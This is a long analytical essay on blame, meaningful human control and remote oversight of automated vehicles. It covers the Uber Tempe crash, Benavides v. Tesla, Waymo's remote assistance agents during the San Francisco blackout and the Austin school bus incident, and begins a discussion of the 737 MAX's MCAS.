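The board's statement of probable cause begins with Vasquez, who failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber's failures as contributing factors: the company assessed risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and had no adequate way of dealing with complacency, which is the tendency of supervisors to stop checking a system that usually works. The statement ends with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

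The evidence against Vasquez is strong. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators logged unusual events, but its data showed no such use. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. If that is true, her employer's software helped to distract her, but she still wasn't watching the road.

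The board also faulted Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them, so it knew that the person it relied on in an emergency might be looking at a phone. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode without a reprimand, and had received an award for her performance.

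The National Transportation Safety Board does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Still, a reader could easily mistake its list of causes for a ranking of guilt.

The county attorney's office in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. Polk returned the question of Vasquez's liability to Phoenix and recommended that an expert analyse what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

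Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. As NHPR reported, her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, and said of the crash, "It was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only". Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury examined the company's design.

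### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people may blame the nearest operator, who had little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including an airliner crash in which blame fell on the pilots.

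Tempe partly fits the pattern. Engineers and managers chose the braking limits, the one-second delay and the single operator, but only Vasquez, the operator in the car, was convicted of a crime. However, Elish's concept applies to people with limited control, and Vasquez could have disengaged the system at any time by touching the brake. Whether the concept fits her case therefore depends partly on whether she could really have prevented the crash.

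### Knowledge, time and means

The argument for excusing her goes like this:

1. A person is to blame for failing to prevent a harm only if they had the knowledge, the time and the means to prevent it.
2. When the car needed Vasquez to act, she lacked at least one of these.
3. She is therefore not to blame for Herzberg's death.

Most people would accept something like the first premise, but it has a gap, because a person can be responsible for their own ignorance. A surgeon who doesn't read a patient's notes cannot plead ignorance of an allergy. In a 1983 paper, *Culpable Ignorance*, the philosopher Holly Smith called this kind of earlier choice a "benighting act", one that leaves a person without knowledge they later need. The premise should therefore cover knowledge that the person would have had if they had done what they ought to.

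**Knowledge.** Vasquez did not know that Herzberg was in the road, but she would have known if she had been watching. Police later recreated the scene with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and a driver could see the officer from 194 metres away. In the widely seen dashcam video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video.

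Her knowledge of the car is less clear. The board found that she understood how the system worked in general. But if Uber did not tell its operators that the car would give no warning during the first second of an emergency, she could not have known how completely it depended on her. Ordinary owners know even less about their cars. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers of partly automated cars. The drivers had worked out theories of what their cars could detect but could not check them. One had concluded that his car would not avoid anything that didn't look like a cone. Such a theory is an unsafe basis for deciding when to intervene, but someone who relied on one would have a better excuse than Vasquez.

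Whether Vasquez had enough time to respond depends on whether it is measured from the alert or from when she could first have noticed Herzberg. The alert left her 0.2 seconds, which is too short for anyone to respond. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies the car as Level 3 and asks whether it is reasonable to expect an instant response. If her only duty had been to answer a request, as it is for a driver under Regulation No. 157, she would have a complete defence. But Uber had told its operators to watch the road constantly, with their hands hovering over the wheel. The board calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Two seconds is short given how long drivers take in the takeover studies, but someone already watching the road with a foot over the brake has much less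 to do than someone who has to put down a magazine.

Vasquez had the physical means to stop the car, since the brakes and steering worked. It is less clear that she had the mental means, because people who supervise reliable machines lose attention even when they try to keep it. The board called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which explains a good deal but doesn't quite excuse her. The camera shows her putting a phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, when that evening's drive could not yet have bored her. Perhaps she had learned from 73 uneventful laps that she could get away with using the phone. Even so, an operator who starts a television show is more to blame than one whose mind wanders despite real effort, because she has stopped trying to pay attention.

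So the second premise holds for the moment when the alert sounded, but not for the seconds before it. Vasquez was to blame for not watching the road in those seconds, but not for responding too slowly to the alert.

The prosecutor made the same point more strongly with the remark about Vasquez's "one job". Vasquez had accepted the duty to watch. She was trained and paid to do it, she knew phones were forbidden, and Herzberg's life depended on it. This is a good reply to anyone who sees her as only a victim of the design. But accepting a duty does not relieve others of theirs. Uber also had a duty to people crossing the road, who had agreed to nothing, and it could not meet that duty by hiring someone to do a job that it knew people often failed to do. If a hospital relied on one exhausted nurse to catch every wrong dose, and the nurse slept through a shift, both would be at fault.

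How much blame she received also depended partly on luck. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds along the same stretch of road, more than four times as long as in the moments before the crash. Her conduct was at least as bad then, but nobody was crossing, and without the later crash no court would have heard about it. The design of Uber's software was also just as dangerous on every earlier lap.

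### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

Another worry is that nobody will be responsible. *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, argues that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines these gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

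Tempe does not seem to be one. No engineer decided that the software should classify Herzberg as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, but people did decide to discard an object's history when its class changed, to hold back the brakes and to send out operators alone. They did not need to predict that particular mistake to know that the software would sometimes misclassify people. Many people in a large company made these decisions, which makes it hard to prosecute any one of them but doesn't mean that nobody was responsible.

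This makes a responsibility gap, where there is no one to blame, almost the opposite of a moral crumple zone, where one person gets too much of the blame. A gap can encourage a crumple zone, because a company or court that can't easily trace a failure through a thousand employees can still blame the person in the driver's seat.

Philosophers have tried to prevent both problems by asking what it takes for people to be in control of an automated system. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions:

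- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. A person was walking across the road, which everyone involved would have regarded as a decisive reason to slow down. The software could not reliably respond to that reason, but it did respond to Uber's wish to avoid unnecessary hard braking, which mattered much less.

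The tracing condition is less straightforward. Taken literally, it would let a company put someone in the driver's seat and trace every crash to them, deliberately creating a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven prevent this by requiring the person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. Vasquez knew that she was responsible for watching but may not have known how the car would behave in an emergency. The engineers knew how it would behave, but Uber had no dedicated safety manager to answer for the risk of testing it on a public road. Uber's car also failed this condition if the same person must understand the system, accept responsibility and be able to act.

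### How people divide the blame

Like courts and companies, other people also focus on the nearest person. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people allocate blame in experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020, and earlier as a preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). They recruited participants online and gave them short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver that could override the first. In some cars a person drove and a machine could intervene, while in others a machine drove and a person could intervene. For comparison, some cars had two human drivers or two machines.

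The stories involved two kinds of mistake. In a bad intervention, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver overrides it, killing the pedestrian, so only the second driver makes a mistake. In a missed intervention, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver does nothing, so both make a mistake. The Tempe crash was roughly a missed intervention with a machine as the main driver.

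When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person, regardless of which was the main driver, so the role alone can't explain the difference. When both drivers were people or both were machines, participants blamed the two about equally. They therefore seem to blame a machine less when the other driver is a person.

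These were brief stories about invented crashes, and participants did not learn how long the person had to react or what the manufacturer knew. Niek Beckers and colleagues examined the driver's time to react in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (*Scientific Reports*, 2022). Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. This is more troubling than Awad's result because it suggests that people can accept that someone lacked the time or means to act and still blame them.

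In four experiments with 1,045 participants, published in *Risk Analysis*, Peng Liu and Yong Du compared similar crashes caused either by the automated system or by the human driver. Participants judged the crashes caused by automation more harshly, and blamed the system and its makers more than they blamed the human driver in the equivalent crash. Only one party was at fault in each crash, so this does not directly contradict the earlier findings. People may readily blame a machine that fails alone, but be more lenient when a person was also careless. None of these later studies exactly replicates Awad's experiments.

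Awad and colleagues concluded that if juries think as the study's participants did, they will be too lenient towards manufacturers when both driver and car are at fault. Lawsuits would then put too little pressure on companies to make shared control safe. They suggested that national regulation might have to supply that pressure instead. A jury in Miami has since decided a case where fault was shared in this way.

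### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. According to the electric-car news site Electrek, the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

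McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which in that Tesla prevented the cruise control from braking but left the automatic steering on. This was technically an override, but he probably didn't see it as one. He testified that he had expected the car to brake for anything in front of it. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car. The system therefore had information that the driver lacked, but it couldn't brake because he was pressing the accelerator.

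Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars like this one, which people and software take turns driving. They distinguish a driver's immediate intentions from more distant reasons, such as plans and values. A car that speeds up when the driver presses the accelerator responds to what looks like an immediate intention to go faster. McGee's more distant reasons surely included not killing anyone, but the car did not respond to those. But a designer can't let the car override the pedal whenever pressing it seems to conflict with the driver's more distant reasons, because drivers sometimes accelerate to escape danger.

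In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury ordered it to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives these figures in a report on Tesla's appeal.

Awad's experiments would predict this split, in which both parties were at fault and the person got twice as much blame as the manufacturer, but not the punitive damages. Awad's participants judged brief descriptions, while this jury spent weeks hearing how Tesla had designed and promoted Autopilot. That may have made the jurors much less lenient towards the company, although one verdict isn't enough to establish this.

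Tesla's best argument is that McGee was speeding, wasn't looking and was pressing the accelerator. He had the time and means to stop the car, and would have known he needed to if he had been watching the road. The jury accepted that McGee was to blame, but his blame doesn't answer the case against Tesla, which was that it had sold a system with a defective design and inadequate warnings. A company that sells a driving system can restrict where drivers use it. The two people by the parked car could do nothing about either party's failure.

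Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of those states want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending and objects to any legal duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard.

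The foundation's argument is weaker than it sounds, because how much a company contributed to a crash is a separate question from whether its conduct deserves punishment. A company could be responsible for a third of the harm and still have behaved very badly. The size of the award is easier to challenge, because it depends on how Florida's legal limit applies.

The same kind of override came up again in 2026, when the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The finding establishes that the driver had final authority over the car's speed, but not whether the driver meant to take it or whether the car should have made it so easy to take by accident. If courts treated every override as the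 end of the manufacturer's responsibility, a company could reduce its liability by making its system easier to override, even when that made the car more dangerous.

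## Waymo's robotaxis and their remote helpers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car's software has low confidence about what to do, there is no driver to take over, so the car can send a question to a person in an office, who may be on another continent. That person gives advice, and the car continues to drive itself. This avoids relying on someone like Vasquez to watch the road for hours. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and someone has to be free to answer and get the answer right.

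### How the car asks

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the system in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had written to seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo calls these people remote assistance agents. A request goes like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently go on, as an extra check.
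2. Waymo's system passes the question to an agent who is free and certified for that type of request. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean, while others involve finding a way round an obstacle.
3. The agent replies with a piece of information or a suggested path. On average, the reply reaches the car within "a matter of seconds".
4. Meanwhile the car keeps making its own decisions, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers.
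5. If an answer does arrive in time, the car decides whether to use it, and the agent returns to the pool.

Agents don't watch any car between requests, so they avoid the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. They still face the other problem she described, because they have seconds to understand a scene they know nothing about when they join. McNamara's letter doesn't describe the agent's screen, but it cites Waymo's 2024 explainer, which shows agents working from live camera video and a 3D picture of the car's surroundings. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, told Markey in its reply that its remote staff can see and hear what the car does and see its planned next move.

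The car may reject a remote agent's suggestion. McNamara gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space and followed the agent's next suggestion. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the car has final authority over its path. The one exception is a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, which lets a specially trained agent make the car creep forward at 2 mph, though nobody had used it outside training.

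If a remote helper doesn't answer, the car is supposed to handle the situation itself. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, formally requires this. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a lorry that gets no reply should still be safe, for instance because it can pull off the freeway. McNamara wrote that a Waymo car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to stop. Two months earlier, many of Waymo's cars had stopped in traffic lanes instead.

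### Seventy agents and an undisclosed number of questions

About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles a week. Half the agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. McNamara declined to give a ratio of agents to cars, calling it confidential, but these figures imply roughly one agent for every 43 cars.

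The ratio means little without the number of questions each car asks. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked all seven companies for that number and none would give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo said that the figure is a trade secret and that it would mislead, because cars resolve most of their questions themselves. The second reason is partly fair, since a count of every request would make the cars look more dependent on people than they are. But Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed what the car did. That figure would not have had this problem, and Waymo withheld it too.

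The Senate report also criticises the companies' communication delays. Typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility, a smaller company, admitted to a worst case of 500. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous.

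This seems the weakest of its complaints about Waymo. A delay of a tenth of a second matters very little to someone who needs several seconds to read a question and look at a picture. It would matter more for Tesla, because its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, and a tenth of a second matters a great deal to someone steering. Tesla gave Markey no figures for delay.

Criticism of the agents' qualifications is stronger. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to have a Philippine driving licence, but not an American one. None of the other six companies allowed this, except that Motional exempts a few staff whose disabilities prevent them from getting a licence. McNamara had already answered some of this criticism, saying that the overseas agents learn local road rules, that Waymo retrains them every six months, and that only American staff handle the most complex emergencies.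 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025. This is reassuring about training, but even a simple question can have serious consequences, and an agent can't always tell which questions do.

Markey asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate the industry's use of remote staff and said he was drafting a law to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

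### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are built to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that this was right. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

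The city's account is much harsher. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a hearing held by the city's supervisors in March 2026, more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and the emergency services moved at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters' way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

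Waymo apologised at the hearing. Its representatives said the surge in requests had also slowed the phone line that emergency crews use to reach the company, and city officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour. So the backlog also delayed the people trying to clear the cars. Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff.

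Like the wheelchair user on Forbes Avenue, whoever was waiting for that ambulance had no part in the exchange between the cars and the agents. The cars' caution protected their passengers and the people crossing in front of them, but the patient bore the risk of the delay. Under the definition used here, this was an ethical failure whether or not the patient came to harm, because an avoidable delay put someone in danger.

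### Why the queue grew

How often can each car ask before 70 agents fall behind? Waymo has not published how long an answer takes, so assume 30 seconds, including the time to read the question and look around. Each agent can then give two answers a minute, and all 70 together can give 140. With 3,000 cars, that is

3,000 / 140 ≈ 21 minutes

between questions from any one car. If cars ask more often than that on average, the queue grows. If answers take only 10 seconds, each car can ask about every seven minutes. In practice the limit is tighter, because agents take breaks, are not all certified for every question, and can't save up idle time for a busy spell.

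On an ordinary day, seventy agents may be plenty. Suppose each car is waiting for an answer 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Then about 30 cars will be waiting at any moment, and almost always between 14 and 46, so seventy agents would almost never be too few. But if a blackout causes a third of the fleet to need help at once, 1,000 cars will be waiting. Assuming that the cars need help independently is the same mistake as multiplying the separate failure rates of Serve's three sensors, because one event can affect many cars at once.

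The queue then makes itself longer. Suppose that 1,500 cars are in the dark part of the city, that each drives for three minutes between questions, and that all 70 agents serve only these cars. The agents can reach each car once every 10.7 minutes. Each car drives for three minutes and then waits for nearly eight, so more than 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars send no new questions.

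These figures are invented, and Waymo's own total of 7,000 crossings suggests that something else went wrong as well. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have handled them all in 50 minutes, which would have been easy over an evening. Either the requests came in a very short burst, or answers took far longer than 30 seconds, or cars stuck in the gridlock were sending other requests too.

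Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Companies may have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can cause far worse delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive might spend 30 seconds on a car that can't move because the car blocking it is 200 places further down the queue.

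A threshold for asking that is sensible for each car can still fail for the fleet. Under the expected-cost rule, the person's advantage over the robot has to exceed *S*/*C*. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the switching cost *S* on a quiet evening is about 30 seconds of waiting. In the example above, *S* is nearly eight minutes, so the person's advantage would have to be about 15 times larger to justify the same question. This assumes that each second of waiting does the same harm, which is not true of a car in the middle of a junction.

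Even a car that accounted for its own wait would request help too often, because each request also delays the cars behind it. At 140 answers a minute, one more request adds less than half a second to each later car's wait, but with 1,000 cars behind it, the added delay totals about seven minutes. That delay is spread across the other cars, so a threshold based on what is best for one car leaves it out. Electric Elves had the same weakness on a small scale, since Friday's model did not account for how several questions at once would slow the answers.

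Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is a better remedy than hiring more agents, because one report of a power cut can make many requests unnecessary. But it also removes a check. If the cars misjudge dark junctions in some way that nobody has noticed, fewer people will be able to catch it, though 7,000 crossings should have given Waymo a good deal of evidence about how well the cars handle them.

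It does not help when something else, such as an earthquake or thick smoke, makes all the cars unsure. In that case, it matters where each car waits. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a person to get it out. If each car had pulled over before asking for help, the queue would have been just as long, but the ambulance could have got past.

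### The school bus in Austin

In the blackout, the answers came too late. In Austin, Texas, one came in time and was wrong.

Waymo's cars already had a poor record with school buses there. American law generally requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars would sometimes stop for a bus but drive on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were programmed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After a software update changed how they predicted what others would do, some calculated that they were blocking the school bus and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault. By 17 November it had updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars to prioritise staying stopped for the bus, and it filed the recall in December.

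The incident of 12 January 2026 happened after that fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

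The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook it and passed the bus. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The board published this in March 2026 and does not appear to have issued any findings since. It has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account leaves out what the agent saw and how long the reply took. The Senate report raises the possibility that the agent had no American licence, which seems unlikely for someone working in Michigan, or had an outdated picture because of a slow connection. A delay is possible, but the signals were active throughout, so a picture a second or two old should still have shown them.

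The question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" may have been confusing because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. An agent who saw four drivers pass the bus might also have thought that passing was allowed.

### Should the car have believed the answer?

The car had evidence of its own. It had stopped, and the bus's lights and stop arms were in plain view. Let *p* be the probability that the car gave to the signals being active before it asked, and let *e* be the chance that the agent answers wrongly. After a "No", by Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active is

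*pe* / [*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)].

If the agent is wrong one time in 20, this gives:

| Car's estimate before asking | Estimate after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 percent |
| 90 percent | 32 percent |
| 99 percent | 84 percent |

If driving past a loading bus is 50 times as bad as waiting needlessly for a minute, the car should stay where it is unless the chance that the signals are active is below about 2 percent. None of the three rows meets that standard. A single "No" would be enough only if the car's initial estimate of that chance had been below about 28 percent. Waymo has not published the car's actual estimate, and the error rate here is an assumption, but under most plausible numbers the car should have kept waiting.

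The case for obeying the agent is that the car asked for help because its own judgment may be wrong. If its estimates are badly calibrated, the 99 percent figure may be unreliable, and a car that always followed its own estimate would gain nothing by asking. The calculation also assumes that the agent and the car make unrelated mistakes, but glare from a sunrise could mislead both if they rely on the same camera. Researchers have mathematical models for the general problem of how much a robot should defer to a fallible person. At a bus stop, though, the car doesn't need an exact answer, because wrongly going is much worse than wrongly staying stopped. It can accept "stay stopped" at once, and treat "go" as a reason to look again or ask a second agent.

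Markey's office takes the Austin incident as evidence against the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. More specifically, the car may be able to reject an unsafe manoeuvre but still act on a false description of the scene. McNamara's example was a suggested path, which the car can check for cyclists and other obstacles. In Austin the agent supplied a fact, which may have changed what the software classified as safe. If the software no longer classified the bus as an active school bus, driving on would pass every check, provided that no child was in the way.

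The agent could also become a moral crumple zone. Waymo judges its agents on how correctly and quickly they handle requests, and McNamara wrote that a mistake leads to "instant decertification" until the agent has retrained. That is a reasonable precaution if the agent was careless, but if the picture was poor or the question confusing, it would punish the agent for a design fault, and the next agent would get the same question.

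Incidents continued after the recall. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, and that school districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to operate while pupils were travelling to and from school. In November NHTSA began a formal review of whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

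Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, though those months include the summer holidays. But the recall corrected the cars' own priorities, which doesn't protect them from a wrong answer from a remote helper.

### Roadworks, a police roadblock and an officer's hand signals

In November 2026 Waymo's cars got into trouble with people other than its agents. On 5 November three cars drove into a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past a traffic break on Highway 280. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, usually so that someone can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The robotaxi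 briefly drove onto the shoulder to get round, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

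Waymo also filed two recalls on 19 November, which according to Rivers appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer.

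When one of these cars fails to follow an instruction, it may not have recognised the instruction, or it may have recognised it and given something else priority. Only the second fault resembles disobedience, even if no defiance is involved.

Waymo's earlier freeway recall, in the summer of 2026, involved faults in both recognition and priority. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars in Phoenix that did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into roadworks. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The report attributes this to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The school bus fault of autumn 2025 involved only priority, since those cars had recognised the bus and stopped for it.

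The collision at the junction fits neither description, because the car interpreted the officer's instruction correctly and followed it, then apparently treated it as over once it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver would remember being told to wait. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, because it discarded its earlier data on Herzberg each time it reclassified her.

The traffic break is the hardest to classify. Hogan thinks the software could not interpret an unfamiliar situation. This is plausible, because the software could have treated a police car weaving slowly across a freeway as a hazard to steer around. But the footage would look the same if the software had identified the police car and prioritized getting clear of it over staying behind it.

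These failures need different repairs. A car that misses closure signs needs better detection or advance notice of planned roadworks. A car that ranks its priorities badly needs a different ranking, and a car that stops following an officer's instruction too soon needs to keep following it until someone cancels it. Waymo's summer fix tried to improve both recognition and priorities, and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It also let agents do more to help a car that had already entered one. Waymo resumed freeway trips in late June, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

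More remote assistance would be of limited use here. Like the laboratory robots that request help below a confidence threshold, a Waymo car does so only when its confidence is low, so misclassifying a traffic break as slow traffic doesn't trigger a request. Waymo's remote agents aren't watching the car, so they won't notice the mistake. The officer and the construction crew know that something is wrong, but they can't send the car a message from the roadside. The officer on Highway 280 had legal authority over the robotaxi but could exercise it only by physically getting in the car's way.

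Waymo called the November events "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and pointed out that the ones in closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries. It had finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November, but was still working on a fix for closed lanes later that month. Waymo also cites a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. If that figure is right, replacing its cars with human drivers would probably get more people hurt. But the figure covers only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes or drives between the cones towards a road crew without hitting anyone.

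## Three aircraft systems and the question of who should prevail

The police officer on Highway 280 had authority over a robotaxi but no way to command it. Pilots have the controls in front of them, but whether they can prevail over a machine that gets something wrong depends on its design. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, moved part of the tail automatically, though pilots could in principle stop it. TCAS, which most airliners carry, tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision but leaves the flying to them. Auto GCAS, on the US Air Force's F-16s, takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground.

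### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle, these engines tend to push the nose up further, towards a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this in manual flight with the flaps up. If the measured angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

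The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which move the stabiliser electrically. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS would start again if the sensor still gave a high reading. The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, not to the total. If pilots undid only 2 degrees each time, the error would grow by half a degree per cycle, and after five cycles the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of place.

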